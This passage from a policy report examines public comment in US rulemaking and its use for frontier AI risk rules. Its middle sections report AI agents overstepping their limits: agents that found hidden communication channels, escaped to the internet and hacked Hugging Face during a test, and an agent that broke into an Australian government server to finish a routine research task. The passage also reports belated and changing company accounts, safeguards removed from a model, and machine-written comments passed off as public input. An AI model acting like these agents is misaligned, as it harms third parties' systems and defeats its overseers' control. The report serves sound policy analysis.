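Many comments come from mass campaigns, in which an organisation gives its supporters a letter to send. Agencies do not count comments as votes, but these letters might matter politically, by alerting members of Congress or by convincing officials that the public cares.

The largest study of form letters, *Lost in the Flood?* (2020) by Steven Balla and three colleagues, covers 1,049 mass campaigns on 22 EPA rules. According to the summary in Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, a draft chapter on pressure campaigns, the EPA was more likely to mention longer, more sophisticated comments than form letters. Several kinds of change in the final rules also matched the requests in the sophisticated comments more closely. Balla and his colleagues concluded that legal duties affect an agency's response to comments more than political pressure does.

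Judge-Lord objects that this comparison is between two parts of the same campaign. The Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation, may send the EPA a long comment from its lawyers while its members send thousands of short letters. The letters are meant to give the lawyers' comment more weight, so it isn't surprising if the agency cites the lawyers. A better test would compare similar technical comments with and without a campaign behind them.

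To run that test, Judge-Lord began with more than 58 million comments that US agencies received between 2005 and 2020, and drew two smaller samples from them. One covered 31 rules that had attracted a mass campaign, and the other 45 rules that had not but on which the same organisations had commented. Researchers grouped the organisations into 256 coalitions, some with a single member, and scored each on how fully it got what it asked for, from −2 if the rule moved in the opposite direction to 2 if the agency met most of its requests.

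In 2015 the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers issued a rule on which waters the Clean Water Act protects. A coalition of fifteen environmental organisations supported it with a 69-page technical comment from the NRDC and about 944,000 letters. The agencies made some of the changes the coalition wanted, so the coalition scored 1. A coalition of three environmental groups also scored 1 on an earlier EPA rule about fine particles in the air, without sending any mass letters.

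Across the whole sample, there was little evidence that campaigns helped. Business-led and other private coalitions scored about 0.4 points higher on average when they ran a campaign, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Public interest coalitions scored about one point lower when they ran one. One version of the analysis suggested that campaigns might start to help once they approached a million comments, but few campaigns are that large.

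The negative result does not show that letters from the public make agencies less sympathetic, because environmental and consumer groups often campaign against rules they expect to lose on, partly to recruit members and donors for later fights. Most of the negative result came from the Trump administration, when public interest groups campaigned against many proposals that officials were determined to adopt. Judge-Lord tried to reduce this problem by comparing the same organisation's results on different rules. But an organisation still chooses which rules to campaign on, and its chances differ from one rule to the next.

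Campaigns might also work indirectly, by bringing in members of Congress. Rules that drew more mass comments tended to draw more comments from legislators. According to the chapter's abstract, coalitions did better when more legislators supported them, but in its main statistical test the difference was only about 0.01 points per legislator, well within the margin of error. Coalitions that supported the proposal scored about 1.5 points higher than those that opposed it, a far larger difference. This is unsurprising, because an agency that leaves its proposal alone has given supporters most of what they wanted.

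In the twelve rules Shapiro studied, too, agencies were no more likely to agree when several comments raised the same issue, though they wrote longer replies.

The number of people who write to an agency can be useful evidence of how many want something. Before the FCC proposed to set aside radio frequencies for small local stations, it received 13,000 inquiries from individuals interested in running one. Wagner and colleagues report that these inquiries, along with two formal petitions, influenced the proposal. They showed that there was real demand for the licences. But an agency can't use the number of letters it receives to estimate how likely an AI model is to help someone make a pathogen.

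### Forged and machine-written comments

The number of comments is useless as a measure of public opinion if many of them are fake. In 2017 the FCC received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. *Fake Comments* (2021), a report on the New York Attorney General's investigation, concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

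The forged comments supported both sides. Broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. The marketing firms that were supposed to collect people's consent made much of it up, and often attached real people's names to letters they had never seen. The investigators did not find that the broadband companies had known of the fraud. A college student on the other side used software to submit about 7.7 million comments under invented names.

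The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome, because the FCC's chairman had announced his plan to repeal the rules before most of them arrived. But they made the docket worthless as a guide to what Americans thought, and they attributed views to people who might have disagreed. They also made the real comments harder to find. The commission's staff could discard identical letters quickly, but still had to find the comments that contained new evidence.

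Most of the forgeries in that docket used fixed templates, so analysts could find them by looking for repeated text. Judge-Lord used a similar method to sort comments. A program removed ten-word phrases that came from the proposed rule, then classed a comment as part of a mass campaign if it shared a remaining ten-word phrase with at least 99 others. This works well when people copy and paste, but fails if software words each letter differently.

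Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, demonstrated the problem in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019). He used GPT-2, an early language model, to write comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. A program submitted 1,001 of them to the federal website, more than half of the 1,810 comments the government received. When Weiss asked people to tell the machine-written comments from human ones, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing. He then told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

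The consultation was about a state's request, not a federal rule, and Weiss did not measure whether his comments influenced anyone. But he used a weak model by 2026 standards. Current models can add citations, calculations and technical vocabulary to a letter at almost no cost. A polished technical comment used to be some evidence that its author had expertise or had paid for it, and that evidence is now weaker. Officials may have relied on it, if Cuéllar was right that they give more weight to sophisticated comments.

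Language models could also help people who have expertise but no lawyers. A nurse who understands how a hospital would cope with a cyberattack could use one to find the relevant part of a 300-page proposal and put her point in terms the agency can act on. Agencies can also use language models to group comments by argument instead of wording, which would catch campaigns that a search for repeated phrases misses.

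Automatic sorting can hide the most valuable comments, particularly on rules about rare catastrophes, where one comment may be the only one to describe a certain kind of accident. A program that groups comments by theme might put it with a thousand letters on the same general subject, and an official who reads only the summary would not see the part that was new. Agency staff could reduce this risk by reading a sample from each group, along with the comments that fit the groups least well. They should also check any data or references that a comment relies on, since a language model can invent both.

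### A changed rule does not prove influence

Suppose an agency wants AI developers to report serious incidents within ten days. It expects them to complain about any deadline, so it proposes three days. The developers ask for fifteen, and the final rule gives them ten. A researcher would record that the agency weakened the rule in response to industry comments, although the agency had wanted ten days from the start.

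Shapiro calls this "over-proposing" and gives it as one possible reason agencies accept so many comments on prominent rules. Agencies may also look for harmless concessions to appear responsive while protecting the core of the proposal. Between the proposal and the final rule, a court may also issue a new decision, the White House may ask for changes, or the agency's staff may find a mistake. If a comment asked for the same change, it will look as if the comment caused it.

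Comments may have influenced a rule even if the agency didn't change its proposal. Companies might ask an agency to drop a safeguard while security researchers send evidence that it works. If the agency keeps the safeguard, the researchers' evidence may be the reason. An agency that expects strong objections may also soften a proposal before publishing it, and then have no need to change it later.

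These errors work in opposite directions, so nobody can correct for them by adding or subtracting a few percentage points. The ideal experiment would have the same agency write the same rule twice, once with comments and once without. Since that's impossible, researchers can look for more specific evidence. Influence is more plausible if a comment contains a fact the agency evidently didn't have, and the final rule changes in a way that only makes sense because of that fact. The testimony about engineers and scaffolding meets this standard fairly well, but a company's general complaint that a rule is too expensive, followed by a slightly cheaper rule, does not.

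### Influence does not prove a better rule

Even when a comment clearly changes a rule, the change may be a mistake. The FCC once needed a mathematical model to predict how strong a television signal would be in a given place, because people with poor reception could get certain channels by satellite. The model had to allow for trees and buildings that weaken the signal. After broadcasters objected, the commission cut the proposed allowances by two-thirds. The new model predicted good reception in more homes, which protected the broadcasters from satellite competition.

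Wagner and colleagues describe the cut as a concession to the broadcasters, whatever its scientific merits. Engineers can measure signal strength, and there is no reason to expect the right number to lie halfway between what two industries want. A regulator that set a threshold for dangerous AI capabilities this way could satisfy every company that commented and still choose the wrong threshold.

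Courts sometimes notice when an agency has only tried to please everyone. Judge Richard Posner reviewed an FCC rule on who could own the rights to television repeats. He wrote that the rule gave the impression of "unprincipled compromises of Rube Goldberg complexity" among interest groups, and his court overturned it.

Compromise isn't always a bad sign. In the concrete rule, unions and employers agreed on how high a free-standing masonry wall could be before builders had to brace it. OSHA adopted their figure, though it differed from both the proposal and the testimony of the agency's own experts. The people who build such walls, and those who would be under one if it fell, may well have known better than the experts. But they may also have just picked a number between their two positions, and we can't tell which from OSHA's decision to adopt it.

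These studies also record only whether a rule became stricter or weaker, or how much a group got of what it wanted, not whether the rule protected people better afterwards. When the EPA dropped a test for a chemical, it might have removed a useless expense or missed a cause of cancer, and finding out which would require studying the chemical.

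## Who has the technical knowledge, and does it reach the regulator?

Frontier AI is much harder for outsiders to study than a chemical, because the companies that build the models hold the most revealing evidence. Someone who doubts the EPA's decision to drop a test for a chemical can usually buy the chemical and study it. AI companies test models before release, run some that they never release, and keep the logs of near misses, in which a model did something dangerous without causing much damage. Near misses are especially useful for writing rules about rare catastrophes because there are few disasters to learn from.

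Frontier developers often run more advanced models internally than they offer to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block high-risk cyber activity. The agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, found an unintended way to communicate, got access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody could have predicted this just by studying OpenAI's public products.

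### The Medicare portal

A month earlier, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into an Australian government website, and the government didn't hear about it for twelve weeks. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions, and expected it to use published statistics. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), after failing to get non-public data from another government institute, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, then read internal files and wrote a test file. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the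 agent accessed anyone's medical records.

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to review what its models had done earlier, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12. According to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia, OpenAI's chief executive met Australia's deputy prime minister on September 1 and the breach did not come up. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10. That was 29 days after the internal record and 84 days after the breach.

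The email went to a public tip-off mailbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on September 11 and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that the Australian government's own systems had not detected the breach. If Australia had been consulting the public on AI safety rules in August, nobody outside OpenAI would have known to mention the breach.

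Even after the email, officials had to rely partly on OpenAI's account, which changed. On September 10 the company wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In a later statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

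### Why a company may keep quiet

One reason is liability, since a company's lawyers may well advise it to say as little as possible until it knows exactly what happened. After the Medicare breach, the Australian government sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

Competition can also discourage developers from reporting near misses. A full account may reveal to rivals how a developer trains its models. It may also damage the developer's reputation unfairly, because one that searches hard for incidents and reports them can look more dangerous than one that doesn't search.

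Some details are also dangerous to publish. A precise description of how an agent broke into a server could help the next attacker, and a test of whether a model helps novices make a pathogen could show them where it helps most. OpenAI's framework for reporting incidents, published in September, puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track". This danger justifies delaying publication, but the organisation concerned should still be told without delay. Services Australia couldn't fix the hole in its server until it knew about it, and someone else might have found the hole in the meantime.

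The delay in the Medicare case may also have had a more ordinary cause in OpenAI's procedures. Australia's prime minister said the company's chief executive had admitted to him that they weren't good enough, and OpenAI apologised publicly in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Companies have a reason to share reassuring results, but these can mislead an agency that doesn't see the others. In the worked example above, a test that favoured the lower chance of an accident by 10 to 1 was enough for the agency to drop its safeguard. Suppose the developer can privately run the test ten times and submit only a reassuring result. If the higher chance of an accident is the true one, each run still has a 1 in 11 chance of looking reassuring, so at least one of ten independent runs will do so about 61% of the time. If the lower chance is the true one, at least one reassuring result is almost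 certain.

The result that reaches the agency therefore favours the lower chance by only about 1.6 to 1, which is barely enough to justify dropping the safeguard. With twelve runs, the ratio would be too low to justify it. The agency would be wrong to take the developer's comment at face value, even if every number in it were correct.

### Too much information can also shut people out

A company can also gain influence by supplying more information than others can handle. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls this information capture. She defines it as using excessive information, and the burden of dealing with it, to gain control over a regulatory decision.

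Her argument starts with the law, which requires an agency to consider everything people submit but doesn't limit how much they submit. Appeal courts often limit the length of a brief, so lawyers have to pick their best points. A company commenting on a rule can send everything and leave the agency to sort through it. The company also has a legal reason to send everything, since it may need those arguments on the record if it sues later.

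As the rulemaking file grows, following it becomes more expensive. A company with a lot at stake can pay engineers and lawyers to read it all. A small charity may not be able to, and it also has to persuade donors to fund work on technical details that are hard to connect to any danger they can picture. Some groups drop out partway through or never take part.

Without those groups, the agency loses the people who would have told it which technical points mattered and which were wrong. Officials hear mostly from one side, which is also the only side likely to sue. Wagner doesn't expect officials to give in on every point, but she thinks the pressure probably affects at least some of their choices, especially when they are short of time.

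Information capture differs from the usual idea of regulatory capture, in which companies win officials over with favours or the promise of a job. It can happen even if officials are determined to resist it, and even if no company is trying to manipulate them. But some companies may cause it on purpose, using needless jargon and detail to drive their opponents out.

Wagner also counts secrecy as a way to make it harder for others to get and understand information, so a company can overwhelm an agency with some information while withholding other information. For example, a developer could submit 300 pages on the difficulty of measuring training compute but leave out what its unreleased model did last month.

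The EPA's chemical-testing rules only partly fit the theory. Public interest groups rarely took part, but the agency still rejected most of the industry's comments.

### Do companies flood AI dockets?

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of information capture in comments on AI. They collected 40 federal dockets from ten agencies, including proposed rules and requests for information. They left out form letters and comments shorter than two pages, which reduced the sample from 13,698 comments to 2,664. They then used a language model to extract about 26,500 citations from these comments, more than half of them to websites.

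Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than any other kind of organisation. If companies were overwhelming agencies with technical evidence, we might expect them to cite many. The table compares comments of equal length and sets the citation rate for businesses at 1.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* |
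| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

*This difference from businesses could easily be due to chance.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, and a university comment of the same length would cite nearly ten. Compared with businesses, universities cited far more research, and civil society groups cited more of every type of source. Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as businesses did, though they often represent the same companies. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with the associations making the legal case.

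They conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. The citation counts are weaker evidence for this than they first appear, because Wagner's theory is about volume and the comparison holds comment length constant. In the same statistical model, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations. A company that wrote twice as much as a university would therefore cite about as many sources and give the agency twice as much to read.

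The researchers also left out spreadsheets and supplementary attachments, where a company might put its technical data. This omission probably matters less, since only 165 submissions had more than one attachment and most of the extra attachments were duplicates or background material.

A more serious problem is that citations measure only published knowledge. A developer that describes how its own unreleased model behaved has nothing to cite. Its comment may have few references because its claims are unsupported, or because it knows things that nobody has published. Counting citations can't distinguish between these cases or reveal what a company has left out. A comment that OpenAI wrote in late August could have cited fifty excellent papers without mentioning the Medicare portal.

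Tran and colleagues also counted how often commenters cited work by their own organisation. Slightly more than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study did so at least once, but 38 made 54.8% of all the self-citations. These 38 may be shaping the published evidence that agencies see, but they aren't all companies. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions.

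About 40% of the research works that universities cited were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. These figures don't support the paper's statement, at one point, that businesses most often refer to their own research. When businesses did cite their own research, they relied more on preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed. Preprints made up 64% of their 117 self-citations, compared with 38.5% for universities. A preprint may be sound, and in a fast-moving field it may be the only evidence available, but an agency has more checking to do before relying on one.

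The dockets also cover AI in general. The form letters that the researchers removed included some from people in the animation industry who were worried about copyright, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Companies might behave differently on a rule about tests for dangerous capabilities, where they know much more than anyone else. Since many of the consultations have not led to a regulation, the study can't show whether the evidence influenced anyone.

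### Whose research does an agency use?

Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators in which respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. But an agency may use evidence from some commenters more readily than from others.

Desmarais, Hird and Costa (2019), in *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking*, tested whether public comments changed the research the EPA cited in its regulatory impact analysis (an account of expected costs and benefits) for a major emissions rule. They compared the research cited before and after the public commented, and used similarities in wording to judge whose comments the changes followed. Members of Congress and industry groups had the strongest effect.

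This was only one rule, and similar wording can't prove that a comment caused a change, since the EPA's staff may have found the same study themselves. But if the pattern holds for AI, the universities and charities that cite the most research may not be the ones whose research an agency uses. Counting citations in a docket would then overstate their influence.

### Making developers report

A legal duty to report would leave developers less freedom to choose which incidents and test results the government sees. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in 2024. To prevent a company from repeating a test and reporting only the run it prefers, a reporting rule would have to cover every run.

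If Australian law had required OpenAI to report a breach within three days of discovering it, the government would have heard by about August 15, nearly four weeks sooner than it did but still 58 days after the breach. A deadline that runs only from discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for breaches. The law would therefore also need to require developers to monitor their models, for example by regularly searching their logs for attempts to get around access controls.

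Lawmakers also have to decide which incidents developers must report. A law that covered only catastrophes would have missed the Medicare breach, which killed nobody. But requiring developers to report every oddity would create the flood of information that Wagner describes. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and a company could bury a serious incident among thousands of trivial ones. An agency could instead ask for a one-page account of each serious incident and keep the right to demand the logs. It should also require corrections, since the first account may be wrong, and have someone check for new reports more than once a day.

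Developers will share more if they can do so in confidence. An agency could receive the full results of a dangerous-capability test and put only a summary in the public docket. Narayan proposes that New York share confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

However, the public can't check secret evidence, and courts require agencies to disclose the data they rely on. An agency could let a few outside experts, bound to secrecy, read the full reports, then publish as much of their assessment as is safe. It should also make companies justify each thing they want to keep secret, because they will be tempted to call embarrassing facts trade secrets.

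### Outside evaluators and whistleblowers

Confidential reports still depend on what a company says about itself. Outside evaluators can run their own tests and give the agency results the developer would prefer to keep private. But they need access to unreleased models, which a developer can refuse unless the law requires it. If the developer also chooses and pays the evaluators, they have a reason not to upset it.

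Testing can itself be dangerous, since the attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation. Evaluators may also miss dangerous behaviour. The model that broke into the Medicare portal was answering a question about skin medicines, so a separate test of its hacking skills might not have revealed that it would hack a government server to finish a routine task. Evaluators would be more likely to find such behaviour if they could also read the logs from ordinary training.

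Employees sometimes know about an incident that their company hasn't reported. Some of OpenAI's staff knew about the Medicare breach for at least four weeks before the company told Services Australia. With a protected channel to the government, they might have reported it sooner. But if nobody at the company noticed the breach before OpenAI's review, the channel wouldn't have helped until then.

A public docket is a poor place for an engineer to warn about her employer's AI, because disclosing company secrets there could get her fired, sued or called alarmist. A private channel with legal protection would reduce those risks. The officials who run it would need enough technical skill to tell a real danger from a misunderstanding, and the power to obtain the company's records.

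### Paying for other experts

An agency may receive the documents it needs and still have nobody except the developers to explain them. Wagner proposes appointing advocates when one side is missing from a rulemaking. She also suggests that courts defer more to an agency if groups on different sides took an active part. This would encourage agencies to seek out missing groups, though a group that disliked a rule might stay away to make the rule easier to challenge.

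Funding public-interest experts would address the problem more directly, and it can cost little compared with the rules themselves. Twenty experts at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, or 0.3% of the $2 billion annual cost of the safeguard in the worked example. Even a small improvement in the safeguard could be worth that much.

According to the study of AI dockets, universities and civil society groups already cite a good deal of published research, so spending the money on another literature review would probably add little. Paying people to examine test reports, repeat the calculations and follow a rule from the first draft to the final text would be more useful. Wagner says poorly funded groups have to abandon this work.

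Many people with the right skills have worked for a frontier developer or hope to, so an agency would have to check for conflicts of interest. It should also make sure the experts' pay doesn't depend on which side they take. The experts would still need access to the developers' confidential evidence, because otherwise they could study only the models and results the companies chose to release.

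## What happened when US agencies asked for comment on frontier AI risks?

Between February 2024 and March 2025, US officials asked for comments on four projects that dealt at least partly with catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Only one was a proposal for a binding rule, which would have made developers report on their largest models. The Commerce Department proposed it but never issued a final version.

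| Consultation | What officials asked about | Time for comments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model weights | Whether to restrict models that anyone can download | 30 days, February–March 2024 | A report advising against restrictions for now |
| Misuse risk | Draft voluntary guidance for developers | 45 days in 2024, two months in 2025 | A second draft |
| Reports from developers | A proposed binding rule | 30 days, September–October 2024 | No final rule |
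| AI Action Plan | What a new administration should do first | Five weeks, February–March 2025 | A White House plan |

### Models that anyone can download

The first consultation was about model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI model responds to its input. Some developers keep the weights secret and let people use the model only through a website or other service they control. Others publish the weights, so anyone can run, study and adapt the model on their own computers. Developers who publish weights can't take them back or see what people do with them. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, as researchers did to one of Meta's models in 2023 for less than $200.

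In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights and report back to him. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the department that advises presidents on telecommunications and the internet, ran the consultation. Its request appeared in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, on February 26, almost four months after the order, and gave the public 30 days to respond, until March 27. NTIA asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

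In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) counted 326 comments and sorted them by author. Individuals sent 241 (74%), 81 of them anonymously. Firms sent 30, universities and think tanks 25, non-profits 17 and trade associations nine. NTIA reports a total of 332. Late submissions may explain some of the difference, since the federal cybersecurity agency sent its views in May and Aaronson and Moreno list no comments from government bodies.

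NTIA published the resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. NTIA concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones, and to decide in advance what evidence about each would lead it to act.

An appendix shows how this could work for weapons. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with an AI model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a master's degree could make one with materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting the models or the materials. If the same person needed materials that only licensed sellers could supply, the government would do nothing.

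### Did NTIA listen?

Aaronson and Moreno write that NTIA mentioned having asked for comments but neither shared them nor showed how they had influenced its report. The claim that NTIA didn't share the comments is hard to accept, because anyone can read them on the government's website, which is partly why Aaronson and Moreno chose the United States for their study.

NTIA says it based its findings "in large part" on the comments and other conversations with outsiders, and its endnotes quote dozens of comments by name. But an agency can quote comments just to support a conclusion it had already reached. There was no draft report to compare with the final one, so the best evidence of whether the comments influenced the findings is how NTIA used particular ones.

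OpenAI, which keeps the weights of its leading models secret, told NTIA that it had caught government-linked hackers using its models and cut them off. It said it could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. NTIA evidently thought about what this evidence meant instead of just copying it into the report. It accepted OpenAI's point but added that the hackers had used closed models even though open ones were available, which didn't help OpenAI's case.

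The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model for designing DNA and proteins, someone had trained it further on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Once a model's weights are public, therefore, other people can add a dangerous ability that the developer chose to leave out. The centre also pointed out that Evo was too small to meet the executive order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which required tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

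NTIA wrote that the government should consider capable biological design tools of any size, and that size alone was a poor guide to which models needed monitoring. The comment may have helped persuade the agency. But the executive order had already set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, so officials knew about the general problem before anyone commented.

It is even harder to tell where NTIA got its main idea, "marginal risk", which is the extra danger from publishing a model's weights, compared with keeping them closed and with existing tools such as search engines. The idea makes restrictions harder to justify, because a danger doesn't count if people could cause it just as easily without open weights. NTIA reported that commenters generally agreed with the approach and quoted 17 of them in a single endnote, including Meta, Microsoft, the US Chamber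 of Commerce and several digital rights groups. But NTIA's request for comment had already cited a Stanford paper on open models, whose lead author then sent a comment in favour of studying marginal risk. NTIA might well have adopted the idea without any comments.

### How long the government has to act

The comments were probably most useful on timing. NTIA acknowledged that evidence of a danger might appear only after a developer had released the model, when it would be too late to withdraw the weights. It suggested watching closed models for early warnings, since open models usually catch up, and called the lag between them the "policymaking runway".

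Commenters disagreed about how long open AI models take to match closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, compared test scores and estimated about a year and a half. Unlearn.AI, a company that uses AI in medical research, put the gap between OpenAI's closed models and similar open ones at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, said the gap had once been about 28 months, but that Meta had matched one of OpenAI's models in about eight months. Meta said no general estimate was possible. A Georgetown research centre suggested asking the developers about their plans, but warned that they might not answer.

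The difference could determine whether an agency has time to take public comment and finish a rule. Commerce published its proposal on reports from developers 317 days after the executive order. The mine-shelter rule, for which Congress had set a deadline, took 198 days to get from proposal to final text. If a rule on open weights took as long at each stage, it would take about 17 months. If open models are a year and a half behind, the government could narrowly finish the rule before a dangerous ability became available to everyone. If they are eight months behind, people could download a model with that ability before the agency had proposed a rule.

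NTIA quoted the conflicting estimates side by side and recommended that the government measure the gap regularly. This was a sensible response to the disagreement, and better than picking a number in the middle. But several commenters used nearly the same words, which suggests they were answering a question NTIA had asked. They supplied evidence on a problem officials had already noticed.

### Whose comments did NTIA use?

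Individuals sent three-quarters of the comments, but they are much less visible in the report than organisations. The first 124 of its more than 280 endnotes cite many organisations and a few named people, but no anonymous commenters. Some anonymous commenters had given their profession, such as artist or systems engineer, so officials had at least a rough idea of what they might know.

There are innocent explanations for this. An organisation's comment is more likely to contain data, and an official may not want to rely on a claim if she can't check who made it. NTIA also had no legal duty to respond, because it had issued only a request for information. Still, it could have told readers how many people supported restrictions, summarised the most common arguments and said why it rejected some of them. Aaronson and Moreno are right that without this, a systems engineer who commented can't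 know whether anyone read her comment.

Even if the anonymous commenters were ignored, they largely got the result they wanted. According to Aaronson and Moreno, they strongly favoured open-source AI, and NTIA advised the government to leave open models alone for the time being. The Open Technology Institute, a think-tank programme that NTIA quoted several times, praised the outcome in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024). Its praise is weak evidence that the consultation was fair, since people tend to think well of a process that reaches their own conclusion.

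The report was also limited by what people knew in early 2024. The executive order had named the evasion of human control as a danger, but NTIA dealt with it in an endnote, which called the risk "as-yet speculative" and said AI agents could not yet perform complex or open-ended tasks on their own. About two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. NTIA's judgement may have been reasonable at the time, but a government that had treated the report as a settled list of risks would have missed one of the most important. This is a good reason to follow NTIA's advice to keep monitoring.

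### Australia and Colombia

Aaronson and Moreno compare the American consultation with Australia's, on responsible AI in general, and Colombia's, on a plan for adopting AI ethically. Given those topics, we can learn little about rare catastrophes from either, but the comparison does show how differently governments can run a consultation.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
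| Comment period | 30 days | About nine weeks | Nine days |
| Comments | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Individuals, 36% of published comments | Academics, 57.5% |
| From the deadline to the government's response | About four months | Over five months | Six days |

Colombia published its draft two days before the consultation opened, but didn't attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and used them to refine the plan. The staff could have read the 73 comments in six days, but they had little time to rethink anything. Aaronson and Moreno found that the final plan kept the draft's structure and content.

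Australia did more. Besides taking written comments, it held a virtual town hall and eleven roundtables, which together drew about 550 participants. The government then published a response that linked its plans to what people had said. For example, it set up a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards after several submissions called for specialised oversight. It also responded to suggestions from an anonymous individual, the software company Salesforce and the insurance industry.

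Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems too harsh on Australia, whose expert group was a modest but real step. They also criticise all three because less than 1% of the population took part, but that would be a poor standard for rules on catastrophic risk. In the United States, 1% would be about 3.4 million people. The net neutrality docket received more than six times that many comments, but most of them were fake.

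Their criticism of how the governments advertised their consultations is more useful. NTIA announced its consultation in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the government's journal, neither of which a hospital's security manager is likely to follow. It also held two public events, but mainly to hear from experts in policy and technology. To learn about new accident scenarios, an agency needs to reach the people who run hospitals, laboratories and power grids, but it doesn't need millions of comments.

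### The only binding rule

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) that would have given the government regular information about frontier models. It would have applied to anyone in the United States who was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. It also covered owners of very large computing clusters.

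These companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter. The bureau would then have sent them questions, which they had to answer within 30 days. The questions would cover:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from attack
- who held the model's weights and how they secured them
- the results of "relevant" red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour
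- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security

The bureau particularly wanted to know whether models could help people make biological weapons, find flaws in software or copy themselves. It promised to keep the answers confidential. The proposal did not let the bureau stop a company from training or releasing a model.

The direct cost would have been small. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies, and perhaps none, were above the thresholds, and that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Even at $200 an hour, that is $1 million a year for the whole industry. The companies might have disputed the estimate, but it would have to be 2,000 times too low for the reports to cost as much as the $2 billion safeguard in the worked example.

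Commenters had limited room to influence the proposal. The President had already decided by executive order that companies must report, and the bureau noted that the order also dictated much of what they must report. The bureau welcomed comments on everything but particularly wanted advice on how often companies should report, how to collect and store such sensitive information, and where to set the thresholds.

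### Less frequent reports, or more people reporting?

Developers could reasonably ask to report once or twice a year instead of every quarter. Training a frontier model takes months, and a company's plans may not change much from one quarter to the next. The proposal partly allowed for this by letting a company with nothing to report just say so, and stop after seven such quarters in a row. But quarterly reports would already have been slow for anything urgent, and annual ones would have been much slower.

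If the rule had been in force in 2026, the bureau could have waited months to learn of the Medicare breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, so if the bureau had happened to ask about such incidents in mid-July, OpenAI's answer might just have included it. Otherwise, the next notification was due on October 15, and OpenAI's answers to the bureau's questions could have arrived as late as mid-November, two months after its belated email to Services Australia on September 10. The rule was designed to tell officials what companies were training, and it would have needed a separate deadline for incidents.

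People worried about safety could object instead that all the information would come from the companies. An employee who thought her employer had left out a bad test result would have had no way to report it through the system, and neither would an outside researcher who had found a dangerous flaw. The word "relevant" made this worse, because a company might decide that an embarrassing test wasn't relevant.

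An agency could grant both of these requests. Companies would need to file routine reports less often if employees and researchers could report urgent problems directly. The bureau could have opened a confidential mailbox for them without making a rule, but legal protection for employees would probably have required a new law.

### Why there was no final rule

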